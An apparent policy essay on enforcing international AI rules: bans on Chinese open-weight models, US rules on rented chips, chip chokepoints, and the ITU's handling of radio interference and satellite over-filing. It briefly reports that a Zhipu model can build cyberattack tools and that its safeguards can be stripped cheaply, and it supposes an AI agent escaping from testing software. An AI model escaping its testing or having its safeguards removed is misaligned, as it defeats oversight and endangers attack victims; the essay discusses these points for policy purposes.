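Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. An import ban would therefore have no sale to block or invoice to trace, and once a company has downloaded a model, nothing more needs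 to cross the border.

The investigation shows that a government can find out which AI a large company uses by asking. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, all provided information to the committees. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking against any of them in the parts of the report it reviewed. But a ban would give companies a reason to be less forthcoming, and three companies in seven months is a slow rate of inspection.

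The committees recommend an AI "bill of materials" that lists the models in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such rules could work fairly well for government suppliers, banks and other businesses that already face audits. Trager and colleagues point to schemes that track certified timber from forest to shop. Timber sellers cooperate because certified wood can fetch a higher price, whereas a company that saves money by using an uncertified model has an incentive not to cooperate.

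A market is also easier to close before companies depend on the product. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. The committees compare this with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks kept buying for years after Congress warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

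Criminals are a different problem because they don't need a lawful market. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached in autumn 2026. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An import ban might have kept DeepSeek's models out of Korean products without preventing the attack.

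American restrictions on the Chinese developer Zhipu have the same weakness. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell to it but does not stop it from giving its models away. The committees report that an American developer found Zhipu's latest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. They estimate that removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

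The best time to control open weights is therefore before publication. Under the proposal, a certified country's regulator could require a developer to keep dangerous weights secure, but the IAIO could not require this of developers in countries that stayed outside the scheme. Once copies are circulating, even the Commission could use its recall power only on companies it could identify.

### Renting chips in a data centre

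Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is much harder to hide than a file. But for years, American export controls covered the sale of chips and not their rental. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, advised that they did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in Malaysia.

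A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule goes by the ultimate parent company, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

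"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, not far below the 1,000-chip threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 operations, but more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. A Chinese company could therefore train a model large enough to need a licence under the IAIO's scheme without crossing the American threshold, though not a frontier model.

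A company could try to rent just under the limit from several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together to prevent this, but separate operators may not know about each other's customers. A company could also hide its ownership, as spyware makers have done. The Atlantic Council found that they systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. Except for American-owned buyers, the same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. BIS therefore seems to expect some evasion.

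The November rule also removed the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The United States now has a stricter rule on rented chips but no specific export category for the models companies train on them.

Data centres are a less effective place to control the use of existing models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and Airbnb's copies of Qwen already run on American servers. A government could ban data centres from hosting uncertified models, but the operators would have to find out what their customers were running, and smaller models do not need a data centre.

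### Withholding chips

Far fewer companies make the essential inputs for AI chips than sell AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. One company performs close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, which gives a score of about 90² = 8,100. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

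| Market | Index | Number of equal-sized companies that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Most large economies would have to cooperate to close the market for models, but the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could do much by themselves to cut off advanced chips. Akimitsu also points out that the danger of such a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, because it is usually too small a share of the final cost for a price rise to matter much.

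The same is true further up the supply chain, where China has the advantage. Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, scores close to 9,800, and China produces almost all of it. If the IAIO's members withheld chips from China, China could withhold gallium and other minerals from them.

Chip controls could delay a country that wanted to train a larger model, but they would do little about the models it already had. They would also give China another reason to build its own supply chain.

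American chip controls are also difficult to use as an incentive to join a treaty because the November rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. China could not escape the rule by regulating AI well. Trager and colleagues say certification would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient. If China expected to remain cut off even with a certificate, the offer of chips would give it no reason to seek one.

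### Could countries that only use AI refuse it?

Most countries have no frontier developers and little part in the chip supply chain. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), argue that these countries still have regulatory power. A government can enforce its own law against a local hospital, bank or software company that uses a foreign model, without help from the developer's home country. These businesses are more numerous and less powerful than the developers, so they are less able to resist regulation or hire away the regulator's experts. Those that follow the rules also benefit when the government punishes competitors that don't.

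Hacker and colleagues are less confident about regulating the developers themselves, because they think only a handful of governments can enforce their rules abroad. They advise the rest to form coalitions and work through international standards bodies, where each country's national body usually has one vote. If a large market then accepts those standards as proof of compliance, as the EU can under its AI Act, foreign developers have a commercial reason to follow them.

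However, users may not want to refuse the best product. Despite years of official warnings about Chinese technology, American companies adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies and utilities to keep putting lower initial costs ahead of security. Businesses could press their government to make exceptions, especially if competitors abroad were using the banned model.

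How much a country loses by refusing a product depends on what it can buy instead. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could threaten to stop importing refrigerators from countries outside the treaty because they could buy similar ones from each other. The use of frontier models is also spread among about a dozen providers, so a country could probably give up one of them without losing much. But it would lose far more by giving up every model from an uncertified United States, and a small country could hardly expect the US government to change its laws to keep such a small market.

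Open-weight models make a government's threat to refuse a hosted service more credible, because its businesses would have an alternative. This would help the IAIO's members only if the alternative came from a certified country. If the best open-weight models continued to come from an uncertified China, businesses could use them to get around the ban.

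## The telecommunications model: national licences and shared frequencies

A ban on uncertified AI would need constant policing, because businesses could save money by evading it. People who prefer the telecommunications model point out that many of its rules need very little policing. If two radio stations in the same area use the same frequency, listeners to both hear noise, so each company has good reason to stay on its own frequency. Supporters of this model argue that an AI treaty should begin with rules that companies already have good reason to follow, which national governments could enforce with little help from an international body.

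The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, began for similarly practical reasons. In the mid-nineteenth century, clerks had to copy out telegrams by hand at each border, and 20 European states founded the union in 1865 to speed this up. In CircleID's *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?*, Jovan Kurbalija argues that without international agreements, AI tools such as ChatGPT would likewise stop at every border. This seems exaggerated for AI itself, since chatbots spread to most countries without an AI treaty. But they reached their users over networks that depend on common technical standards, most of which companies adopted voluntarily.

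### From the ITU's Constitution to a company's licence

The ITU's Constitution is a treaty among its 194 member states. It makes the Radio Regulations, a separate and much longer set of rules, binding on all of them. Governments revise the Regulations at world conferences, normally every three to four years. Private companies feel the effect of three provisions:

- Article 6 of the Constitution requires each member to make the operators it has authorised obey the ITU's rules, if they provide international services or could disrupt another country's radio.
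- Article 45 of the Constitution forbids stations to cause harmful interference, which means endangering a safety service or seriously degrading or repeatedly interrupting any other radio service.
- Article 18 of the Radio Regulations forbids a private person or company to operate a transmitter without a government licence.

Military radio is largely exempt.

Suppose a Portuguese mobile phone company's masts disrupt calls on a Spanish network. The Spanish regulator traces the signal and reports it to the Portuguese regulator, which can order the company to reduce its power or change frequency. If the company refuses, Portugal can fine it or withdraw its licence. Neither company needs to deal with the ITU. If the two governments cannot agree, they can ask the ITU's staff for help and then take the matter to its Radio Regulations Board. The member states elect the board's 12 members, who serve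 as individuals. The ITU's constitution also allows arbitration. The ITU cannot fine anyone.

Article 45 protects only services that follow the Radio Regulations, so an operator that ignores them loses its right to complain when someone else disrupts its signal.

### Why radio companies mostly keep to their frequencies

Suppose two companies run radio stations on either side of a border, with two channels available. Each earns $10 million a year if it has a channel to itself. If both use the same channel, many listeners switch off and each company earns $2 million. Once the governments have given each station its own channel, a company that moved to its neighbour's would lose $8 million a year, so it would keep to the agreement even if nobody monitored it.

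Suppose two AI developers agree to test every new model for three months before release. One that skips the tests reaches the market first and takes some of its rival's customers.

| One company's yearly profit, $ million | Both keep the rule | It alone breaks the rule | Only its rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate radio channels | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Three months of testing | 10 | 12 | 5 |

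If both developers skip the tests, neither gains an advantage, and each earns $7 million because a few accidents put customers off. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whether or not its rival runs them. It earns $12 million instead of $10 million if the rival tests, and $7 million instead of $5 million if the rival doesn't. Both are therefore likely to skip the tests, although each would earn more if both tested.

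A government could change this with a fine, but the fine would have to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. Skipping the tests is worth $2 million a year to each developer. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed $8 million.

Radio companies do disagree about who gets the better channel. If one channel reaches farther and is worth $12 million, and the other is worth $8 million, both companies will want the first. But once governments have settled the question, the company with the weaker channel has no reason to move, because its income would fall from $8 million to $2 million. Governments can therefore argue fiercely over frequencies at an ITU conference and still find that their companies respect the result.

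The example also assumes that interference hurts both stations equally. In practice, a powerful station can drown out a weak one while suffering little interference itself. Thousands of private stations went on the air in Italy after its Constitutional Court ended the state monopoly on local broadcasting in 1976, and neighbouring countries have long complained that Italian stations interfere with their FM radio. The ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the Radio Regulations Board's summary of its meeting that summer, lists the old cases as unresolved and notes new ones. Italy had suspended talks with France on FM frequencies because the European Commission had opened infringement proceedings against it. The Board reminded Italy that its ITU obligations still applied, and blamed Italy's difficulties on its own decision not to follow a 1984 regional frequency plan.

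Self-interest doesn't prevent deliberate jamming either, because whoever does it wants the signal to fail. At the same meeting, Russia complained of intentional interference from Ukraine with a satellite that carries Russian television channels.

### How private companies joined the ITU

For much of the twentieth century, most governments ran their countries' telephone networks themselves, so the ministry that negotiated an ITU treaty often managed the network it covered. The United States, with its private telephone companies, was the main exception, and Kurbalija notes that it has favoured a business-led approach since the ITU's early conferences. From the 1980s, other countries began to privatise their operators and let in competitors, so their governments had to regulate companies instead of instructing their own staff.

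Private operators had taken part in the ITU's technical committees for decades before its members wrote the rights of companies into the Constitution in 1998. Companies can join any of the ITU's three sectors, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. These Sector Members can chair meetings, help choose which questions a sector studies, and take part in adopting its technical recommendations. But only member states, with one vote each, can vote at the conferences that revise the Constitution and the Radio Regulations or elect the ITU's leaders. Companies still influence these conferences, partly because many governments include company employees in their delegations.

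The ITU's recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into its own law, but companies often follow them anyway. Phone manufacturers, for example, had a commercial reason to support H.264, a video compression method that the ITU developed with two other standards bodies. It became so common that a phone unable to decode it would have failed to play much of the video on the internet.

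Governments have found it much harder to agree on the International Telecommunication Regulations, a binding treaty on how networks in different countries exchange traffic. They wrote it in 1988, when state monopolies still ran most networks, and met in Dubai in December 2012 to update it. Of the 144 states entitled to sign the new version, 89 signed, including Russia, China and many African and Arab states. The United States and most European countries refused, mainly because they feared that new clauses on network security and spam would help governments justify control over the internet. States that did not accept the new text remained under the old one, so the ITU now has two versions of the treaty in force.

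The members have not resolved this split. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, some governments wanted to reopen negotiations before the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, while others wanted to stop reviewing the treaty altogether. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how they had settled the disagreement. The European Union opened its negotiating position, set out in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), by defending the "multistakeholder" model, under which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions about the internet with governments.

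Frontier AI raises both kinds of question. Engineers from rival countries could probably agree on how two AI systems should exchange data, as they did on video, but a clause about what an AI system may tell the public would revive the argument from Dubai.

### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, works in Iran on smuggled terminals, although Iran has not authorised it. The Radio Regulations Board has had the case since March 2023. Iran's complaint is mainly against Norway, which filed the Starlink system with the ITU, and also against the United States, which filed other systems that support it.

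In October 2023 the Board asked both countries to have the terminals in Iran disabled, according to de Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*. Norway replied that SpaceX had no practical way to check whether each terminal had entered a country without permission. It also argued that it had no duties beyond the explicit text of the regulations, and that going further could cut off legitimate users (ASL19, *Countering Misinformation*, 2026).

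The Board rejected this. Its case record, the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, notes that Starlink had located and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals elsewhere. The Board also held that contracts restricting where customers may use their terminals were not enough. To comply, an operator must have permission from the country where the terminals are or stop them from transmitting.

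In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had not met its obligations. The United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate, and the Board accepted that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies. Iran again asked for a suspension at the next meeting, which ended on 3 July. Neither Norway nor the United States had replied to the complaint. The Board repeated its requests to both countries, told Iran to keep looking for terminals itself, and decided to report the problem to the world radio conference in 2027.

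The Board's record shows that Iran was complaining about unlicensed use, not interference, which probably explains much of the deadlock. A terminal in Tehran works well for its owner and does not disrupt service for SpaceX's other customers, so the company loses nothing by leaving it on. Western governments also have little sympathy for the complaint because Iran cuts off the internet during protests. A similar AI treaty would meet the same difficulty if one country asked another to stop its company from serving users who had got around a national ban.

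### What the ITU does about AI

The ITU's own work on AI consists mostly of voluntary standards. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes a database, launched in July 2025, of AI standards from the ITU and four other bodies. Each step in writing the ITU's own standards requires consensus. In March 2025 it adopted Recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that supporters call it the first international standard of its kind and are turning it into a testing system. No developer has to use it, but it could count as one of the international standards that California's law requires large developers to address.

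In July 2026 the ITU also started groups on "embodied" AI, such as robots, and on verifying the identity of AI agents. Their backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments. Chinese institutions are especially active. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the work on testing models, and the group on embodied AI has Chinese leaders. Stokel-Walker warns that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. An American developer might therefore see a testing standard as a rival's attempt to set the terms of competition, even if the tests were sound.

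The same month, the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but none from the American or Chinese governments. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but it cannot make rules.

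In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, more than 30 civil society organisations objected that the Commission seemed to have no meaningful representation from civil society or universities. They argued that this departs from the inclusive approach the ITU has promoted for over two decades, and that governments and companies may overlook harms to the people AI affects most. They asked for independent members on the Commission and a regular way to contribute to its work. Since the Commission has no formal powers, seats in the groups that write technical standards may matter more. But if companies and governments set the priorities together, outsiders will have less chance to question which standards the ITU should write.

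Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at the July summit that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present political climate. That left national rules with worldwide effects and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. Governments at the Doha conference agreed to make AI part of the ITU's work for the next four years (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*), but the priorities that CircleID lists are standards for security and interoperability, not limits on what companies may build.

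### Which AI problems resemble interference?

The closest match in AI is interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together. If one company's AI agent books a hotel through another company's agent, both must use the same format for the request and the payment. A developer that ignores a widely used format loses business at once.

This incentive weakens if one company dominates the market. In the early 1900s the Marconi company, which had the largest network of radio stations, told its operators not to exchange ordinary messages with ships that used rival equipment. It hoped shipowners would buy Marconi sets instead. Governments responded with a radio treaty in 1906 that required coastal stations to accept messages from ships whatever equipment they carried. A leading AI company might likewise try to gain customers by making its agents work badly with other companies'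 agents.

Agent identity is similar in some ways. If banks and websites admit only agents with a credential they can verify, honest developers will want their agents to carry one. Fraudsters will not, just as an army that jams a signal does not want the frequency kept clear. The standard would still let banks refuse any agent without a credential, but governments would have to stop criminals from stealing or forging credentials.

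Incident reporting is a weaker match. If an agent escapes from testing software that several developers use, they all benefit from knowing how. But a company that reports an escape risks bad publicity and perhaps a fine, so each would prefer to read the others' reports without disclosing its own incidents. An international body could encourage reporting by sharing reports only with companies that contribute, and by removing company names from them. It could not easily tell whether a company had left out its worst incident, which is a good reason for states such as California and New York to make reporting compulsory.

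Dangerous capabilities differ from interference because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon may serve its other customers as well as a safer model would, and the victims may be people in another country who never used it. Governments could still copy the ITU's legal chain by licensing each developer and accepting a duty to enforce the licence terms. But they would be asking companies to give up something profitable, and would need inspectors and penalties that are mostly unnecessary for radio companies on separate channels.

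## Satellite filings and the problem of paper satellites

Radio companies seldom leave the channels that governments have assigned to them, but before the assignment each company wants to claim as much as it can, because a claim costs far less than a transmitter. This is clearest with satellites, where governments have filed with the ITU for many more than their companies are likely to launch. People in the industry call the ones that may never exist "paper satellites", and later companies have to plan around them.

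### Why a company needs a government to file

ITU's *Regulatory procedure for satellite networks not subject to coordination* explains that the Radio Regulations set out the rights and obligations of member states. A company therefore cannot apply to the ITU itself, so it asks a national regulator, which the ITU calls an administration, to file on its behalf. Egypt's regulator, for example, publishes instructions for operators that want it to file for them (NTRA, 2021).

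The administration sends the ITU the technical details, negotiates with other governments and answers for the system once it is running. This is why Iran's complaint about Starlink was mainly against Norway.

### From first request to master register

Suppose a French company plans 1,000 satellites in low orbit to provide internet access, and France files for it in January 2027. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the steps for a system of this kind:

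1. France sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a coordination request, which describes the satellites' orbits and frequencies. The Bureau publishes a general description, known as advance publication, to tell other governments what France is planning.
2. The Bureau has four months to check that the Regulations allow this use of the frequencies, and to identify the countries whose systems the satellites might disturb. Only frequencies that pass the check go further.
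3. Other administrations have four months to comment. A government that the Bureau left out can ask to join the negotiations.
4. France negotiates with each affected government over how the systems can operate without interference, for example by limiting power in certain directions.
5. France notifies the Bureau of the final details, names the companies building and launching the satellites, and confirms that the frequencies are in use. The Bureau enters them in the Master International Frequency Register.

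Some systems in other bands need only advance publication before notification, according to IISL (2014).

France has until January 2034, seven years from its request, to bring the frequencies into use. If it misses the deadline, the Bureau must give at least three months' warning and then cancel the filing, according to the rule text that the FCC reproduced in proposals for the ITU's 2019 conference.

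Registration gives the French system a right to international recognition. Other governments must take it into account when they license their own systems, and a newcomer that causes it harmful interference must end that interference. France does not own the orbit, and another country may fly satellites at the same altitude on other frequencies. If France has failed to reach agreement with some governments, it can still ask for registration, but it must then stop any harmful interference its satellites cause to those governments' earlier systems.

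### The reward for filing early

In a few bands, governments have divided the frequencies and orbital positions among countries in advance. In most others, the rule is first come, first served. Later filers have to "get in line" (Forrester, 2026, *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*), which means coordinating with earlier filers even if those have launched nothing.

A place near the front of the queue is therefore valuable even to a company that will probably never build its system. If an early place would be worth $20 million to a company that did build, and filing costs $50,000, then filing pays whenever the chance of building is better than 1 in 400. The company also knows that its rivals have the same incentive to file. Falle, Wright and colleagues report in *One million (paper) satellites* that in early 2015, governments submitted large filings for OneWeb, SpaceX, Thales Alenia,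 Telesat and KleoConnect within months of each other. They suggest that some companies file for too many satellites, either to impress investors or to sell the rights later, and that others are holding frequencies until technology or demand catches up.

Much of the burden falls on companies that file later. A conference document from Thailand's regulator, NBTC (2015), describes administrations that filed for the same frequencies at positions every one to three degrees along parts of the geostationary orbit. This is the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground. Later filers could wait up to seven years to learn which of those satellites would appear. The Radio Regulations did not require a government to withdraw a filing early when it no longer expected to use it.

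### Tonga's sixteen positions

The best-known case of over-filing began with Mats Nilson, an American businessman. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) traces his history. Nilson had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that dominated international satellite links. He later obtained an American licence for two satellite positions, but the FCC withdrew it in 1985 because his company lacked the money to use them. He retired for a time to Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, and in 1987 began lobbying its king to have the kingdom file for positions.

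In February 1989 the partners registered a company, Tongasat, as Tonga's exclusive satellite agent for fifty years. The king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, held 40 percent of it, Nilson and another American held 20 percent each, and a Tongan accountant held the rest. On 23 March 1990 Tonga claimed sixteen geostationary positions, from which satellites could link Asia, the Pacific and the United States. That was almost 9 percent of the 180 positions in the whole orbit at the two-degree spacing then in use. The ITU charged nothing for the claim and did not ask whether Tonga could pay for a satellite. Tongasat hoped to rent out each position for about $2 million a year, or $32 million for all sixteen.

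Five members of Intelsat protested to the International Frequency Registration Board, the ITU body that handled filings at the time. They argued that Tonga was breaking customary law by storing up positions to lease for speculative profit. In August 1990 Intelsat petitioned the ITU to change its rules. Intelsat had its own stake in the dispute, since it had neglected to reserve the same positions for itself. Van Fossen thinks most opponents minded Tonga's low prices more than its filings. A channel on a satellite in a Tongan position could cost as little as $700,000 a year, less than half the usual price.

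In June 1991 Tonga agreed to give up ten positions, and the Board let it keep six until 1999. Tonga soon added three more, and its nine positions made it the world's sixth-largest holder, behind the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

The positions proved harder to use than to obtain. Tongasat leased several to Rimsat, an American-run company registered on the Caribbean island of Nevis, which filled them with cheap Russian satellites from August 1993. Rimsat went bankrupt in 1995, owing Tongasat $2.5 million, and its Russian supplier took back the two satellites still in Tongan positions. Indonesia had meanwhile moved a satellite into one of the nine positions, and in 1996 Tonga accused it of jamming the signals there. After years of argument, both countries adjusted their satellites so they could share the position. China launched a satellite within one degree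 of a Tongan one in 1994, but agreed to move it to another of Tonga's positions and pay rent.

It is unclear who gained. In 1998 Tongasat could not say how much the Tongan government had received. But other governments probably learned from the 1991 settlement to claim more positions than they wanted, because Tonga had bargained away ten that cost it nothing and kept six that it could rent out.

### Disclosure and fees

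At their 1994 conference in Kyoto, the ITU's members ordered a review of the filing system. According to ITU documents, the idea of "administrative due diligence" came from that review. In 1997 the members adopted it as Resolution 49, which requires governments to disclose details such as a satellite's manufacturer and launch provider. They also shortened the time a filer had to start using its frequencies, which had been up to nine years according to a 1997 ITU account.

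Disclosure makes it harder to maintain a filing for a wholly imaginary satellite, but the government does not have to provide the information until late in the process, so a speculative filing can hold its place for years. The rule does not cover every band. It also requires names but not proof of funding, although the FCC had turned Nilson away for lack of money. Australia proposed much stricter financial requirements for filers in 1997, with little success.

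In the same year the ITU's Council, its governing body between conferences, introduced fees to recover the cost of processing filings, typically tens of thousands of Swiss francs each. Tongasat hoped to earn $2 million a year from each position, so a $50,000 fee would have equaled about nine days' rent. Sixteen such fees, or $800,000, might still have made a company with six employees and little capital think harder about how many positions to claim. This fits Falle and colleagues' finding that the fees eventually helped to partly curb speculative geostationary filings. Member states rejected proposals for fees designed to discourage over-filing. A fee that only covers the ITU's paperwork is unlikely to deter a large company, because it isn't based on the value of the frequencies.

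### Launch deadlines for large constellations

Constellations in low orbit exposed another gap. *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022) explains that one satellite in one orbital plane is enough to bring a whole system into use. A company could therefore secure frequencies for thousands of satellites by launching one. In 2019 the ITU's members adopted Resolution 35, which adds three deadlines after the original seven years. A company must have 10 percent of its constellation in orbit within two years of the end of that period, 50 percent within five years and all of it within seven.

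A company that misses a deadline keeps its filing, but the ITU reduces the permitted size of its constellation. The limit is ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first of the three deadlines, twice the number in orbit at the second, and the number in orbit at the last. The table shows how this would apply to the French constellation of 1,000 satellites if the company fell behind.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Satellites in orbit | Constellation it may keep |
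|---|---|---|---|
| January 2034 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| January 2036 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| January 2039 | 500 | 240 | 480 |
| January 2041 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |

The deadlines eventually remove paper satellites, but they do little to discourage a company from filing for them. Suppose the French company wants 1,000 satellites but files for 10,000. It has 300 in orbit at the 10 percent deadline, so the ITU cuts the constellation to 3,000. It has 600 at the 50 percent deadline, and the limit falls to 1,200. At the last deadline it has the 1,000 it wanted. The company has lost almost nothing by exaggerating, and for nine years other operators have had to allow for 10,000 satellites.

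Falle and colleagues report that governments filed for over 900,000 satellites between the adoption of the deadlines and the end of 2022. They conclude that the rule has not been particularly effective against speculation. It may still help clear the queue. A constellation filed in 2020 does not face its 10 percent deadline until 2029, so the rule has not yet been tested on most filings made since 2019. The rule applies only to certain bands and services.

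### Rwanda, China and SpaceX

Falle and colleagues searched the ITU's database for constellations of ten or more satellites filed from 2017 to 2022. They found more than 300, totalling over a million satellites, which was more than 115 times the number then operating. China had filed about 65 of the constellations and the United States about 45.

Rwanda made the largest single filing in September 2021, for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites. Digital Watch's *Rwanda files with ITU to acquire over 300,000 satellites* gives a lower figure, 327,320, for Cinnamon-937 and a second constellation together. Press reports linked the filings to E-Space, a company founded by the American Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for another 116,640 satellites for E-Space. De Selding's *E-Space registers 116,640-satellite C-band network with ITU through France* at first reported that the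 company was scaling back its Rwandan plans. According to Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites*, E-Space replied that it remained committed to those plans and that the French filing was an addition. By then E-Space had launched three demonstration satellites. Rwanda's seven-year period for Cinnamon-937 ends in about September 2028.

China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, as CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported from ITU records. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, puts the total at 203,000. The CTC-1 and CTC-2 constellations account for 96,714 each. The institute behind them was registered in China only on 30 December and had no website. CTC-1 was already at the coordination stage in January, according to ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*. By June 2026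 Forrester was reporting a Chinese filing for 244,000 satellites.

*Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026) notes that China will not formally secure the frequencies until the systems have passed technical review and met their launch deadlines. However, the filings already give China a place in the queue. If Resolution 35 covers all of CTC-1 and CTC-2, China needs about 19,300 of their satellites in orbit by the end of 2034. Forrester estimates that between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese-made satellites are now in orbit.

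SpaceX's plan for a million satellites is at a different stage. The company applied to the FCC for permission to launch data centres that would run on sunlight in orbit, and the FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026 ​— a national licence, which does not itself give the frequencies international protection. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the conditions, which follow the ITU's timetable exactly:

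| Date | Satellites SpaceX must have launched | Average per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The last rate is about 685 satellites a day. SpaceX has launched more satellites than anyone else, so its application is more credible than most, but the first deadline requires very little of it. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports the same dates. The American Astronomical Society objected that the satellites would damage astronomy, and the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted the FCC to review their effects on the atmosphere and the night sky. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.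 A regulator that considers only radio interference can therefore approve a million satellites without considering most of the harm they might do to other people.

### How companies choose who files for them

A satellite company can file through a country other than its own. Norway, Germany and the United States have filed for SpaceX, and Britain, France and Mexico for OneWeb. Papua New Guinea has filed for the American company Omnispace, and Solomon Islands for the Australian company Fleet Space. According to Space Intel Report, Globalstar registered its current satellites through France but used Germany for a new constellation of 3,080, and SpaceX filed for 29,988 satellites through Tonga in October 2023.

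Governments differ in what they charge, how closely they examine a plan and how much they reveal about the company behind it. Falle and colleagues think companies probably weigh these differences, and they warn of flags of convenience like those of the open ship registries. Filing gives smaller countries a way into an industry they could not otherwise afford to enter, so Falle and colleagues do not accuse them of bad faith. Filing through several governments may also protect a company if one becomes less helpful.

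Companies can choose who files for a constellation, and they can also split it into several filings. SpaceX's second-generation Starlink system went to the ITU in about 22 separate filings. The ITU limits the radio power that a low-orbit system may direct at geostationary satellites, and it has found that some operators split their filings because the whole constellation would exceed the limit. As of 2023, the ITU advised against this practice but had not forbidden it.

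Nobody inspects satellites in orbit the way port officers inspect ships, but a country can refuse to license ground stations that communicate with a satellite. Columbia Communications, an American company, asked the FCC to refuse licenses to ground stations that communicated with satellites in Tonga's orbital positions. The threat is strongest when the country making it has many customers the satellite company wants to reach.

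### Compute quotas and inflated claims

When a government files for a company, both benefit from an early place in the queue, while most of the burden falls on companies in other countries. The government therefore has little reason to question whether the company needs everything it wants. An AI treaty could recreate this problem if it divided a worldwide limit on compute according to what governments said their companies planned to use.

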